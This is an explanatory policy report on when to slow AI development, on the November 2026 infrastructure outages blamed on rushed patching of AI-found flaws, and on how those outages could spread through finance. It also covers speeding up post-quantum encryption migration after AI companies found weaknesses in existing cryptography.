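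The best argument for pausing later is that stronger models may be better at safety research. The AI Futures Project makes this argument against fixed compute minimums, because they slow development most while models are too weak to help much. Gan tested the argument by modeling a 12-month pause in which a company moves its capability research into safety. If research stays equally productive throughout, the best time to pause is immediately, and the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing immediately remains best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end, because an early pause reduces risk over more of the development path.

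Delaying the pause lowers the risk noticeably only if it is also true that half of what researchers learn from early models does not apply to the final ones. Then the best time to start is about nine months in, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if the pause starts at once. So the disagreement is mainly about whether safety research on today's models will still be valid for much stronger ones. Even if it will not, waiting lowers the risk by only three percentage points, and a government that plans to wait might act too late.

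A pause is hardly worthwhile if nobody learns anything from it. Gan calculates that if safety research had no effect, compute minimums would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points and using older research models would raise it by about 17, because people would spend longer with dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by about 5 points, since the company would have more computing power afterwards and would pass through the dangerous levels faster. But that result assumes that catching up rapidly is no more dangerous per step than steady progress, which is doubtful.

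### Speed limits for an uncertain regulator

In Gan's model, the regulator commits to a plan in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who keeps learning but knows less than the company, which may care too little about harm to others. They compare taxes, fixed caps and other rules, and ask which does best under the worst combination of what the company might know privately and how skewed its interests might be.

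The model's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a maximum level for the technology that the regulator sets in each period and raises as evidence comes in. The company may choose any level below the limit without paying anything. If it goes slower than the limit, it does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and in the model this caution always benefits society too. A tax on speed below the limit would gain nothing in the worst case.

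Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that provides the same guarantee and that the regulator would still want to follow later. That is attractive because companies have good reason to doubt governments' promises after European legislators postponed a deadline they had set themselves. Amodei's waiting period resembles such a limit only loosely. To match it, the period would have to lengthen or shorten as evidence about the models came in, but he has suggested only that Anthropic may lengthen its own. The theorem also assumes a single company, so it does not cover what happens if a rival ignores the limit.

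*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, concerns the adoption of a new technology across the economy rather than its development. In its model, society learns about the technology's dangers over time, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. A more productive technology does more damage if it turns out to be dangerous, so it is worth learning more before people depend on it, even though waiting means giving up larger benefits. If AI's potential damage fits that assumption, METR's finding is a reason for more caution in adopting AI.

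### The case against slowing AI

Slowing AI also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might remove. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a safe superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from engineered diseases, so each year without one adds to the total risk from these sources. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce overall existential risk if AI risk is large compared with the others, and to increase it if AI risk is relatively small.

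In Gan's terms, the other dangers are a state hazard for the whole world. If they add up to 0.1 percent a year, and superintelligence would eliminate them, then a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the 75 percent figure is roughly right, but if the risk from AI is 0.2 percent, the delay would have to cut it by more than about half. The argument also works only for AI that is safe and powerful enough to help. Less capable models could make engineered diseases more likely before anything can prevent them.

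Nick Bostrom makes a different argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people already alive. They will all eventually die, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so he compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that under many assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting, and that it is often best to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully.

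About 0.7 percent of everyone alive dies each year. If we assume, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill everybody, a year's delay must lower the chance of catastrophe by more than roughly 0.7 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. Gan's 12-month pause lowers it by 60 points. A year's delay could not meet this threshold if the whole risk were only 0.3 percent. But if future generations also count, even a very small reduction in risk could justify the delay, because extinction would prevent their lives too.

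Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow AI development, presumably because he thinks a delay of months would harm patients much less than a catastrophe would.

Rivals may catch up during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. That is longer than the present lead because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A domestic slowdown can therefore provide about a year of extra time at most. However, American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race ahead, China might steal the resulting models almost immediately. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve security could therefore lengthen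 the American lead.

An international agreement could delay frontier AI by years or decades, but it would take longer to negotiate and would be dangerous if it collapsed. Countries would still have large amounts of computing power that they had not been using to develop AI, and they could suddenly use all of it to race each other. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause can do more harm than good.

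### Early governance without a slowdown

Nearly all these arguments are against delaying development. Requiring a company to report a break-in within 15 days would not harm patients, and having an inspector check whether a test computer is connected to the internet would not help China. Winter and Bullock dispute the common assumption that making development safer must slow progress. In reply to the July letter, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress and several colleagues proposed policies that governments would have little reason to regret even if a slowdown proved unnecessary (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

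Some early rules would cause delays, though. In June, Amodei called for tests modelled on aircraft certification, and people would not benefit from a model until it was certified. Rules that reserve computing power for safety research would also leave less for other uses.

Opponents of a slowdown may also distrust rules that impose almost no burden now. The AI Futures Project says early pacing would set a precedent and make later pacing easier. Someone who thinks later pacing would be a mistake could reasonably see that as a drawback. But the same auditors could also find that a model is safe enough to release, and without them a worried government would have to guess.

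Postponing the preparations could even lead to a longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could order a pause today with almost no preparation, but that the pause would be crude and would leave no computing power for safety research. If several countries had to stop suddenly without a way to check on each other, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips. With auditors and monitoring equipment already in place, they could restrict only the most dangerous work and leave ordinary services running.

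Better evidence would also lower the cost of pacing, because a regulator who knows that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes can choose the cheaper of the two plans. Getting that evidence requires experiments on how much safety research reduces dangerous behaviour and whether the results carry over to stronger models. Governments could pay for those experiments now without slowing any company down.

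## The outages of November 2026 and finance's dependence on shared software

Current models can already find software flaws faster than people can safely repair them, although most proposals to pace AI concern models that do not exist yet. This may have contributed to a series of failures in November 2026, when email, air travel, banking apps and an intelligence agency's internal network all broke down within six days, apparently without an attacker. Banks are particularly exposed to such failures because they run old software, rely on a few shared suppliers and handle very large sums of money.

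### Six days of failures

| Start | What failed | How long | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12, about noon | Microsoft's email and connected services | About 24 hours, with after-effects through the weekend | Reports from 74 countries and territories |
| November 13, 3:30 p.m. | The network behind American air traffic control | Departures stopped for more than four hours | About 12,462 cancelled flights |
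| November 16 | Apps and websites of several large American banks | Not established | Number of customers not established |
| November 17 | The National Security Agency's classified network | On and off for at least two days | Staggered arrivals for most headquarters staff |

KIRO 7's *Microsoft attributes massive global email outage to technical issue* (2026) reported on November 13 that Microsoft at first blamed the outage on a network capacity upgrade. Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026) reported that three days later a Microsoft executive traced it to a hidden bug in a software change that had begun rolling out in July. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because its labs used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

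Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, describes how the failures spread. The bug made servers freeze under heavy load. On November 12, load was high because planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto the email system's gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. When some servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones around the world, and many of those froze too. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding.

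This was a cascade, in which one failure causes others. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60 percent of capacity. If 30 stop, the other 70 have to run at about 86 percent, and if 40 stop, the other 60 have to run at 100 percent. Moving traffic to healthy servers is normally a safeguard, but here the spare servers had the same defect.

The outage also made Microsoft's software slower to remove malicious emails that had already arrived, and it let some users skip the check on suspicious links.

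The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. It acted "out of an abundance of caution" after its network became unstable, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop* page. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) calls this the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The first, in January 2023, followed the accidental deletion of a file.

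Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. Two sites had destabilised the FAA's ageing equipment with roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. At one of them, in El Dorado, Arkansas, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation in the agency's count.

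Customers of several banks reported problems the following Monday, according to Euronews' *US banking app users report widespread outages linked to software bugs* (2026). Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages that week. Apple's iCloud storage and Apple Pay also failed.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, had trouble with its internal network from Tuesday. Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, reports that the network was working intermittently and that one source said it had been unstable for weeks. The agency staggered arrivals so that tens of thousands of people would not log in at once, and it expected backup centres around the country to keep collecting intelligence.

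### Did rushed repairs cause the outages?

On November 18 *The Washington Sun* reported a common explanation for the outages, citing three unnamed people familiar with private talks in Congress. According to the summary in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that organisations were hurrying to fix flaws found by AI, and that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched fixes to the NSA and bank outages.

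The evidence for this explanation is strongest for the banks. On November 24, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed recent banking glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI (Betz 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). (A patch is a small change to a program, usually to repair a flaw.) Moynihan is in a position to know about Bank of America, but less so about its competitors. The fact-checking site Crosscheck found that official explanations from JPMorgan, the FAA and the NSA contradicted the Sun's account, and it rated the main claim misleading (*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress*, 2026). However, it published that assessment six days before Moynihan's statement.

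A patch could plausibly have caused the NSA outage, but the role of AI is unknown. The agency described the work behind the outage as "routine maintenance" (ABC News, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a possible link to a series of software upgrades. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the maintenance affected PHP, a common programming language. According to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), nobody has established whether AI or a person found the vulnerability.

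Microsoft's outage does not fit this explanation well. The faulty change had been running worldwide for more than three months, so that week's rush is very unlikely to have produced it, and the company says AI tools did not cause the outage.

The flight stoppage fits worst, because the later accounts concern new equipment rather than a security repair. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cited sources who blamed a network update. L3Harris later found that two types of router were incompatible and that moving one circuit from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse. Earlier in November, the maker of the new router had said it worked as the installer configured it. On December 1, the head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty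 technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

Officials deny that a cyberattack linked the four events. According to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, expressed "98 percent certainty" that there was no cyberattack and blamed new technology on top of very old computers. Clayton told Congress that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes". Senator Chuck Schumer found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the officials' conclusion.

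Schumer's suspicion is reasonable, but a cluster of failures can happen without a common attacker. Suppose two unrelated organisations each have a 1 percent chance of a serious outage in a given week. The chance that both fail in the same week is one in 10,000. If both then make eight times as many changes to their systems, and the risk rises in proportion, each has an 8 percent chance of an outage, and the chance that both fail rises to about one in 156. The failures would still be separate, as Clayton says, but the same pressure to make changes would make them more likely to coincide.

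Maintenance also caused large failures long before AI could find software flaws. An outage at the NSA in 2000 lasted three days. In 2009, an FAA outage delayed 820 flights, and an inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician. The November outages alone would therefore be weak evidence of a new kind of danger, but the banks also describe a very large increase in the number of repairs.

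### How a backlog of flaws becomes an outage

Software flaws accumulate over decades and become entrenched. Programmers make mistakes, tests miss some of them, and newer systems come to depend on the old code. A flaw that nobody has found does little harm, and changing old code is expensive, so a bank can save money for years by leaving the code alone.

AI models then made it easy to search for the flaws. Tangermann reports that Anthropic counted more than ten thousand that its Claude Mythos model had found in existing software. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc.

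Attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws. A published patch also helps them, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw it fixed. Any organisation that has not yet installed the patch is then in more danger than before it was published.

Companies therefore try to install in weeks updates that they would once have spread over years. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Mythos. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not all the systems it affects.

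The number of patches matters even if each one is quite safe. Suppose each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an outage. With 170 patches, the chance of at least one outage is

1 − 0.999^170 ≈ 16 percent.

With 1,400 patches it is about 75 percent. To return to roughly the old level, testers would have to make each patch about eight times safer, with less time for each one than before. No organisation runs every Microsoft product, so the real numbers would be smaller, although most banks also use software from many other companies.

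### Patching too slowly and patching too fast

A bank that tests patches longer before installing them is less likely to break its own systems but more likely to be attacked in the meantime. Suppose an untested batch of patches has a 10 percent chance of causing an outage that costs $10 million, and every three days of testing halves that chance. Suppose also that until the bank installs the batch, it has a 0.01 percent chance each day of an attack that costs $100 million.

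In this example, each day of waiting adds $10,000 in expected losses from attack. Each day of testing saves more than that until about day 14, when the chance of an outage has fallen to 0.4 percent. If AI made attacks ten times as likely, each day of waiting would add $100,000 in expected losses.

| Days of testing | Expected loss from attack | Expected loss from outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
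| 0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 4 | $400,000 | about $400,000 | about $800,000 |
| 14 | $1,400,000 | about $40,000 | about $1,440,000 |

Four days is now the best choice, but it carries a 4 percent chance of an outage, ten times as high as before. All the inputs are invented, but they illustrate why more outages need not mean that banks are being careless, since even a bank that made the best choice would have more of them. Steinhauer compares a patch to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

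If the bank had repaired the same code a few years earlier, when attackers were less likely to find the flaw, it could have tested for two weeks at little risk. Postponing maintenance therefore leads to both kinds of harm, because it leaves the flaw in place and later forces a hurried repair. Air traffic control had a similar problem with its old copper lines, which L3Harris calls "increasingly unsupportable". The company had replaced more than 70 percent of them by the time the network failed.

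Steinhauer expects the number of new flaws to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, expects the contest with attackers to continue as models improve. Who is right depends largely on whether stronger models keep finding flaws that weaker ones missed, and on how many new flaws companies add as they write more code.

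If Calvin is right, the order in which people get access to a new model matters. If a developer gives banks and software companies access two months before the public, they can use that time to find and test repairs while attackers have only weaker tools. The public's wait is a small development delay, and it lowers risk only if the defenders use the time. A leak or theft of the model would end their head start early.

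### The CrowdStrike failure

The biggest known failure of this kind happened in July 2024, before AI had greatly increased the number of patches. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. On July 19 it sent out a faulty update, and about 8.5 million computers crashed and could not restart properly, including machines at airlines, banks, hotels and hospitals. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but large organisations were the main customers for such software.

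CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected machines could not stay on long enough to receive a fix, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Most American airlines recovered quickly, but Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for 1.3 million passengers. The difference suggests that an organisation's ability to recover can matter as much as the original fault.

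This was a common-mode failure. The computers all failed separately because they had received the same file, rather than by infecting or overloading one another, as Microsoft's servers did in 2026. Having two data centres does not protect a bank from a common-mode failure if both run the same security software.

CrowdStrike had a reason to send its update everywhere at once, because customers are exposed to a new threat until they receive information about it. But if the company had first tried the file briefly on 1 percent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped there. A staged release leaves most customers without the new protection for a few more hours. It works well for faults that appear immediately but poorly for one like Microsoft's, which caused no trouble for three months.

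### How a software failure could spread through finance

Banks pay each other partly with money they expect to receive the same day. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $3 billion, B owes Bank C the same amount, and C owes A the same amount. If all three banks' payment systems work, a small balance can circulate and settle all three debts. If A can receive payments but cannot send them, the money collects at A. B then cannot pay C, although nothing is wrong with B's computers or finances.

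Something like this happened in 1985, when a software error at the Bank of New York stopped it from delivering government securities to buyers. It still had to pay for the securities coming in. By the end of the day it had to borrow more than $22 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

The central bank's own systems can also fail. In February 2021, an automated maintenance process, triggered by mistake during business hours, stopped the Federal Reserve's main payment service for several hours. The service usually moves trillions of dollars a day.

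Shared cloud suppliers, which rent out computing power over the internet, create a second route. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted the payment app Venmo, the trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase, and banks as far away as Britain. A bank that uses two payment companies may think it has a backup even when both rent from the same cloud.

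Telecommunications failures can have the same effect. When the Australian operator Optus lost its network for about twelve hours in November 2023, card terminals stopped working in many shops even though the banks behind them were operating normally.

Cloud suppliers also reduce some risks, because they usually have more engineers and better security than a small bank could afford, and they can patch thousands of customers' systems at once. So moving to the cloud probably makes each bank's failures rarer but simultaneous failures more likely. That may be a good trade for an ordinary customer but not for a central bank concerned with the whole system.

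Software can disrupt finance fastest through automated trading. On August 1, 2012, a technician at the American firm Knight Capital failed to install new code on one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, American share indexes fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Automated selling set off more selling, and many firms withdrew from the market when their systems detected unusual prices.

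AI could make such episodes worse if many firms use the same few models. The firms might interpret the same false signal in the same way and all try to sell at once. When prices fall, lenders demand more collateral from investors who have borrowed, and some of those investors must then sell too.

### What limits the damage

Each of these routes has some protection. If a payment system fails, staff can send the largest payments by hand, often through a backup connection, and delay the rest. This helps because a small share of payments between banks carries most of the money, but it does not help much with millions of card purchases. Payment operators can also stay open late, as the Federal Reserve did in 2021.

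American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, pause again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. The pause gives people time to find out whether the news is real or a machine has malfunctioned. But it doesn't repair anything, and investors who cannot sell shares may sell other assets.

Central banks can lend to a sound bank that is temporarily short of money, as in 1985. They can create the money they lend, so even a very large shortage need not make other banks fail. Lending helps less when nobody knows which banks are sound. If a faulty patch or an attacker corrupted the records of who owns what, and the corruption spread to the backups, a central bank would not know whom to lend to or how much. None of the November outages is known to have destroyed bank records, and Moynihan assured customers that their money was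 safe.

People can also manage without banks for months. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, and people kept trading by accepting each other's cheques, often relying on shopkeepers and publicans who knew the people writing them to judge whether they were good. People in a modern city would probably find this much harder, because they use little cash, shop online and depend on supermarkets that order stock automatically.

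The November outages were far below any threshold for catastrophe. If each cancelled flight had 100 passengers who each lost $500, the cancellations cost about $620 million. Reaching the $100 billion that the Delphi panel counted as catastrophic would take roughly 160 such days. A failure that stopped payments worldwide for several days could plausibly cost more than that. Killing a million people would require much more, such as payment failures that cut off food, fuel and medicine for weeks in many countries while governments failed to distribute them some other way. That is possible, but several independent protections would have to fail first, and nobody has credibly estimated the probability.

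### What regulators required before and after

Financial regulators had already made many rules about computer failures. Under a rule adopted in 2021, an American bank must tell its federal regulator within 36 hours about a serious computer incident, including a failed upgrade that causes widespread outages. Federal regulators can also examine companies that provide certain services to banks. Guidance for bank examiners includes checking how banks test patches.

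The European Union went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report major incidents and plan how to leave a supplier. European supervisors can also inspect the technology companies that finance depends on most, and in November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The law took more than four years from proposal to application. The postponed duties in Europe's AI Act would have added little, since they do not cover a bank's payment software.

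Rules do not always prevent the failures they target. A rule already required Knight Capital to have automatic limits on erroneous orders, and the American securities regulator later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Microsoft was under European supervision when its email failed. Inspectors who visit a supplier occasionally are unlikely to find a bug that the supplier's own tests have missed, but they can ask whether customers can work without the service.

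Rules on AI agents, which can carry out tasks without a person approving each step, are less developed. In September 2026, two months before the outages, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding such agents from their guidance, while the attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. Excluding agents avoids setting detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, but it also leaves banks without a common standard for deciding whether an agent may move money or install a patch by itself. The general duty to run a bank safely still applies, so the agencies could set a few minimum conditions now, such as a record of every action and a way to undo it.

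After the outages, both houses of Congress scheduled hearings on the flight stoppage. The FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 other routers and stopped installing new ones, and L3Harris promised better monitoring. Schumer wanted the findings of his proposed intelligence team by December 1. None of these steps changes what a bank must do before it installs a patch.

Regulators had a specific warning in the CrowdStrike failure more than two years earlier, and could have responded by requiring suppliers of critical software to release updates in stages and provide a quick way to reverse them. Such a rule might have limited the bank outages if a faulty patch caused them, but it probably would not have caught Microsoft's bug or the mismatched routers. Those failures call for other safeguards, such as dividing networks so that one bad router cannot disrupt 17 control centres,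 and running backup servers on different software from the main system. These take years to build, so their absence in 2026 reflects decisions that organisations and regulators made long before AI began finding flaws in large numbers.

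## Replacing the encryption that protects the internet

Banks, software companies, hospitals and governments depend on the same few methods of public-key encryption. If a program uses one of these methods badly, its maker can patch it, but if the weakness is in the mathematics, everyone has to replace the method, which takes years. American and British officials had planned to replace these methods in the 2030s because they expected quantum computers to break them eventually. In December 2026 the officials announced that AI companies had already found weaknesses in some of the methods.

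### Public and private keys

In older forms of encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key, so they need a safe way to exchange it first. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, uses a pair of keys. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other secret for decrypting it.

RSA, one of the two main methods, builds the key pair from two prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key is their product, 33, together with an exponent, say 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. Real keys use products of about 600 digits or more, which ordinary computers cannot factor in a useful time by any published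 method. The other main method, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different hard problem and needs much shorter keys.

A private key can also make a digital signature, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. To sign the number 4, the owner calculates 4^7, divides by 33 and attaches the remainder, 16. Anyone can then check the signature by raising 16 to the public exponent, 3, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, the number that was signed, so the 16 must have come from someone with the private key.

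A web browser uses both tools. It checks a website's signature to make sure the site is genuine, and it agrees with the site on a temporary secret key to encrypt everything that follows.

### What would fail if they broke

Someone who could forge signatures could impersonate a bank's website or sign payment orders in another person's name. Computers rely on the maker's signature when they install software updates, so an attacker could also forge an update that deliberately crashes them, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did by accident. The attacker would still have to get the file to the machines, and banks have other protections, such as payment limits and fraud checks. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists cars and city power grids among the other things that cryptography protects.

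Someone who could break the key exchange could read private traffic, including medical records and government messages. The danger starts before anyone can break it, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a December release in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already doing this. A new encryption method cannot protect messages already recorded, so part of the harm from delay is permanent. A new signature method, however, protects people fully if it arrives before anyone can forge the old one.

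### The search for new standards

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor numbers and solve the elliptic-curve problem. Nobody has built one large enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the American government's civilian encryption standards, asked for replacements in 2016. Cryptographers submitted 82 designs and spent years trying to break them.

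Some of the designs failed late in the selection process. In 2022 a researcher broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, two other researchers broke SIKE, which was still under consideration, in about an hour on a single ordinary processor core.

In August 2024, NIST published the first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

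The United States set its first deadline before the standards were published. In a memorandum of May 2022, President Biden ordered sensitive federal systems to migrate by 2035 (Skadden, 2026). In June 2026, President Trump set earlier dates for the most important civilian systems in *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's own timetable that October. NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

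| Who has to switch | What the deadline covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| American national security systems | New purchases | January 1, 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| Most important American civilian systems | Key exchange | December 31, 2030 |
| Most important American civilian systems | Signatures | December 31, 2031 |
| Highest-priority British systems | Migration | End of 2030 |
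| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | End of the old methods | After 2035 |

The dates for national security purchases and Google come from Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that about 70 percent of British internet traffic had post-quantum encryption by December 2026. A few companies run the most popular browsers and the largest web services, so they can upgrade both ends of a connection without their users doing anything. But the figure measures traffic, so it gives little weight to devices such as payment terminals and electricity meters, which send very little data and whose owners may have to replace the hardware to upgrade. It also covers only encryption and doesn't measure how many systems still accept old signatures.

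### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician who works on quantum computing, proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If

x + y > z,

it is already too late to protect everything.

Suppose the data must stay secret for 10 years (x), migration takes 7 (y), and the break is 15 years away (z). Since 10 + 7 = 17, the organisation is two years late. A message it sends with the old method at the end of year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but attackers can read it from year 15. Messages it sends before year 5 are safe because they no longer need to be secret when the break comes. The excess, x + y − z, is therefore how many years' worth of messages attackers could read too soon.

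The table keeps the 10 years of secrecy and 7 of migration but brings the break closer.

| Years until the break | Messages at risk | When people sent them | Years in which old systems are open to live attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 years' worth | Years 5 to 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 years' worth | From now to year 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 years' worth | From 5 years ago to year 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 years' worth | From 8 years ago to year 7 | 5 |

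In the last two rows the break comes before the migration ends, so attackers can also forge signatures that working systems still accept.

If the break were 20 years away, the organisation could wait three years before starting without exposing any messages. Once x + y exceeds z, each year of delay exposes another year's worth of messages. Under the official dates, a system that finishes replacing its encryption in 2030 protects all its ten-year secrets only if the old encryption survives until 2040, and one that finishes in 2035 needs it to survive until 2045.

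Some data fails the test no matter how fast the migration is. If medical records must stay private for 50 years and the encryption is broken in 15, a hospital that switches today will still have exposed the records it already sent. The test overstates the harm in one respect, because attackers can decrypt only the messages they have recorded, and they cannot store everything.

### The findings of December 2026

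On December 2 the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It disclosed that frontier AI companies had found weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster switch.

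Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its 2030 date, but Whitehouse gave a warning to organisations that had treated the timetable as optional.

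Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported on December 5 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and they are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had planned to migrate their own systems several years from now, but will instead do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

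The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the finding may be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Neither statement establishes which encryption method is weak. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA told operators to remove several common encryption methods without calling any of them broken.

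These findings are separate from the lattice research that Anthropic published on November 30, which describes a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A group of outside cryptographers assessed that attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Previously known attacks would take much less computation, and they are also far out of reach. The group expects the new attack to improve but recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources.

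### Deadlines set for a different threat

Officials chose the dates in the 2030s with quantum computers in mind. Building a large quantum computer takes years of engineering, much of which outsiders can follow, so a government could hope to see the danger coming. But a mathematical discovery can shorten z overnight. In this case, only people with access to the findings could know how much it fell, and even they may not know.

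The two companies have seen the details and cut their own schedules from years to months, which suggests they take the risk seriously. But young companies that run mostly on modern software can also move much faster than a tax office. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) quotes former officials who think the government is preparing for an uncertain future more than responding to a serious break.

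A public hint came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks found with the company's Mythos Preview model. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no working system was affected. On October 27, NIST still published its timetable with the 2035 date. On December 3, 37 days later, it announced that a more aggressive timetable would follow soon, according to Soghoian.

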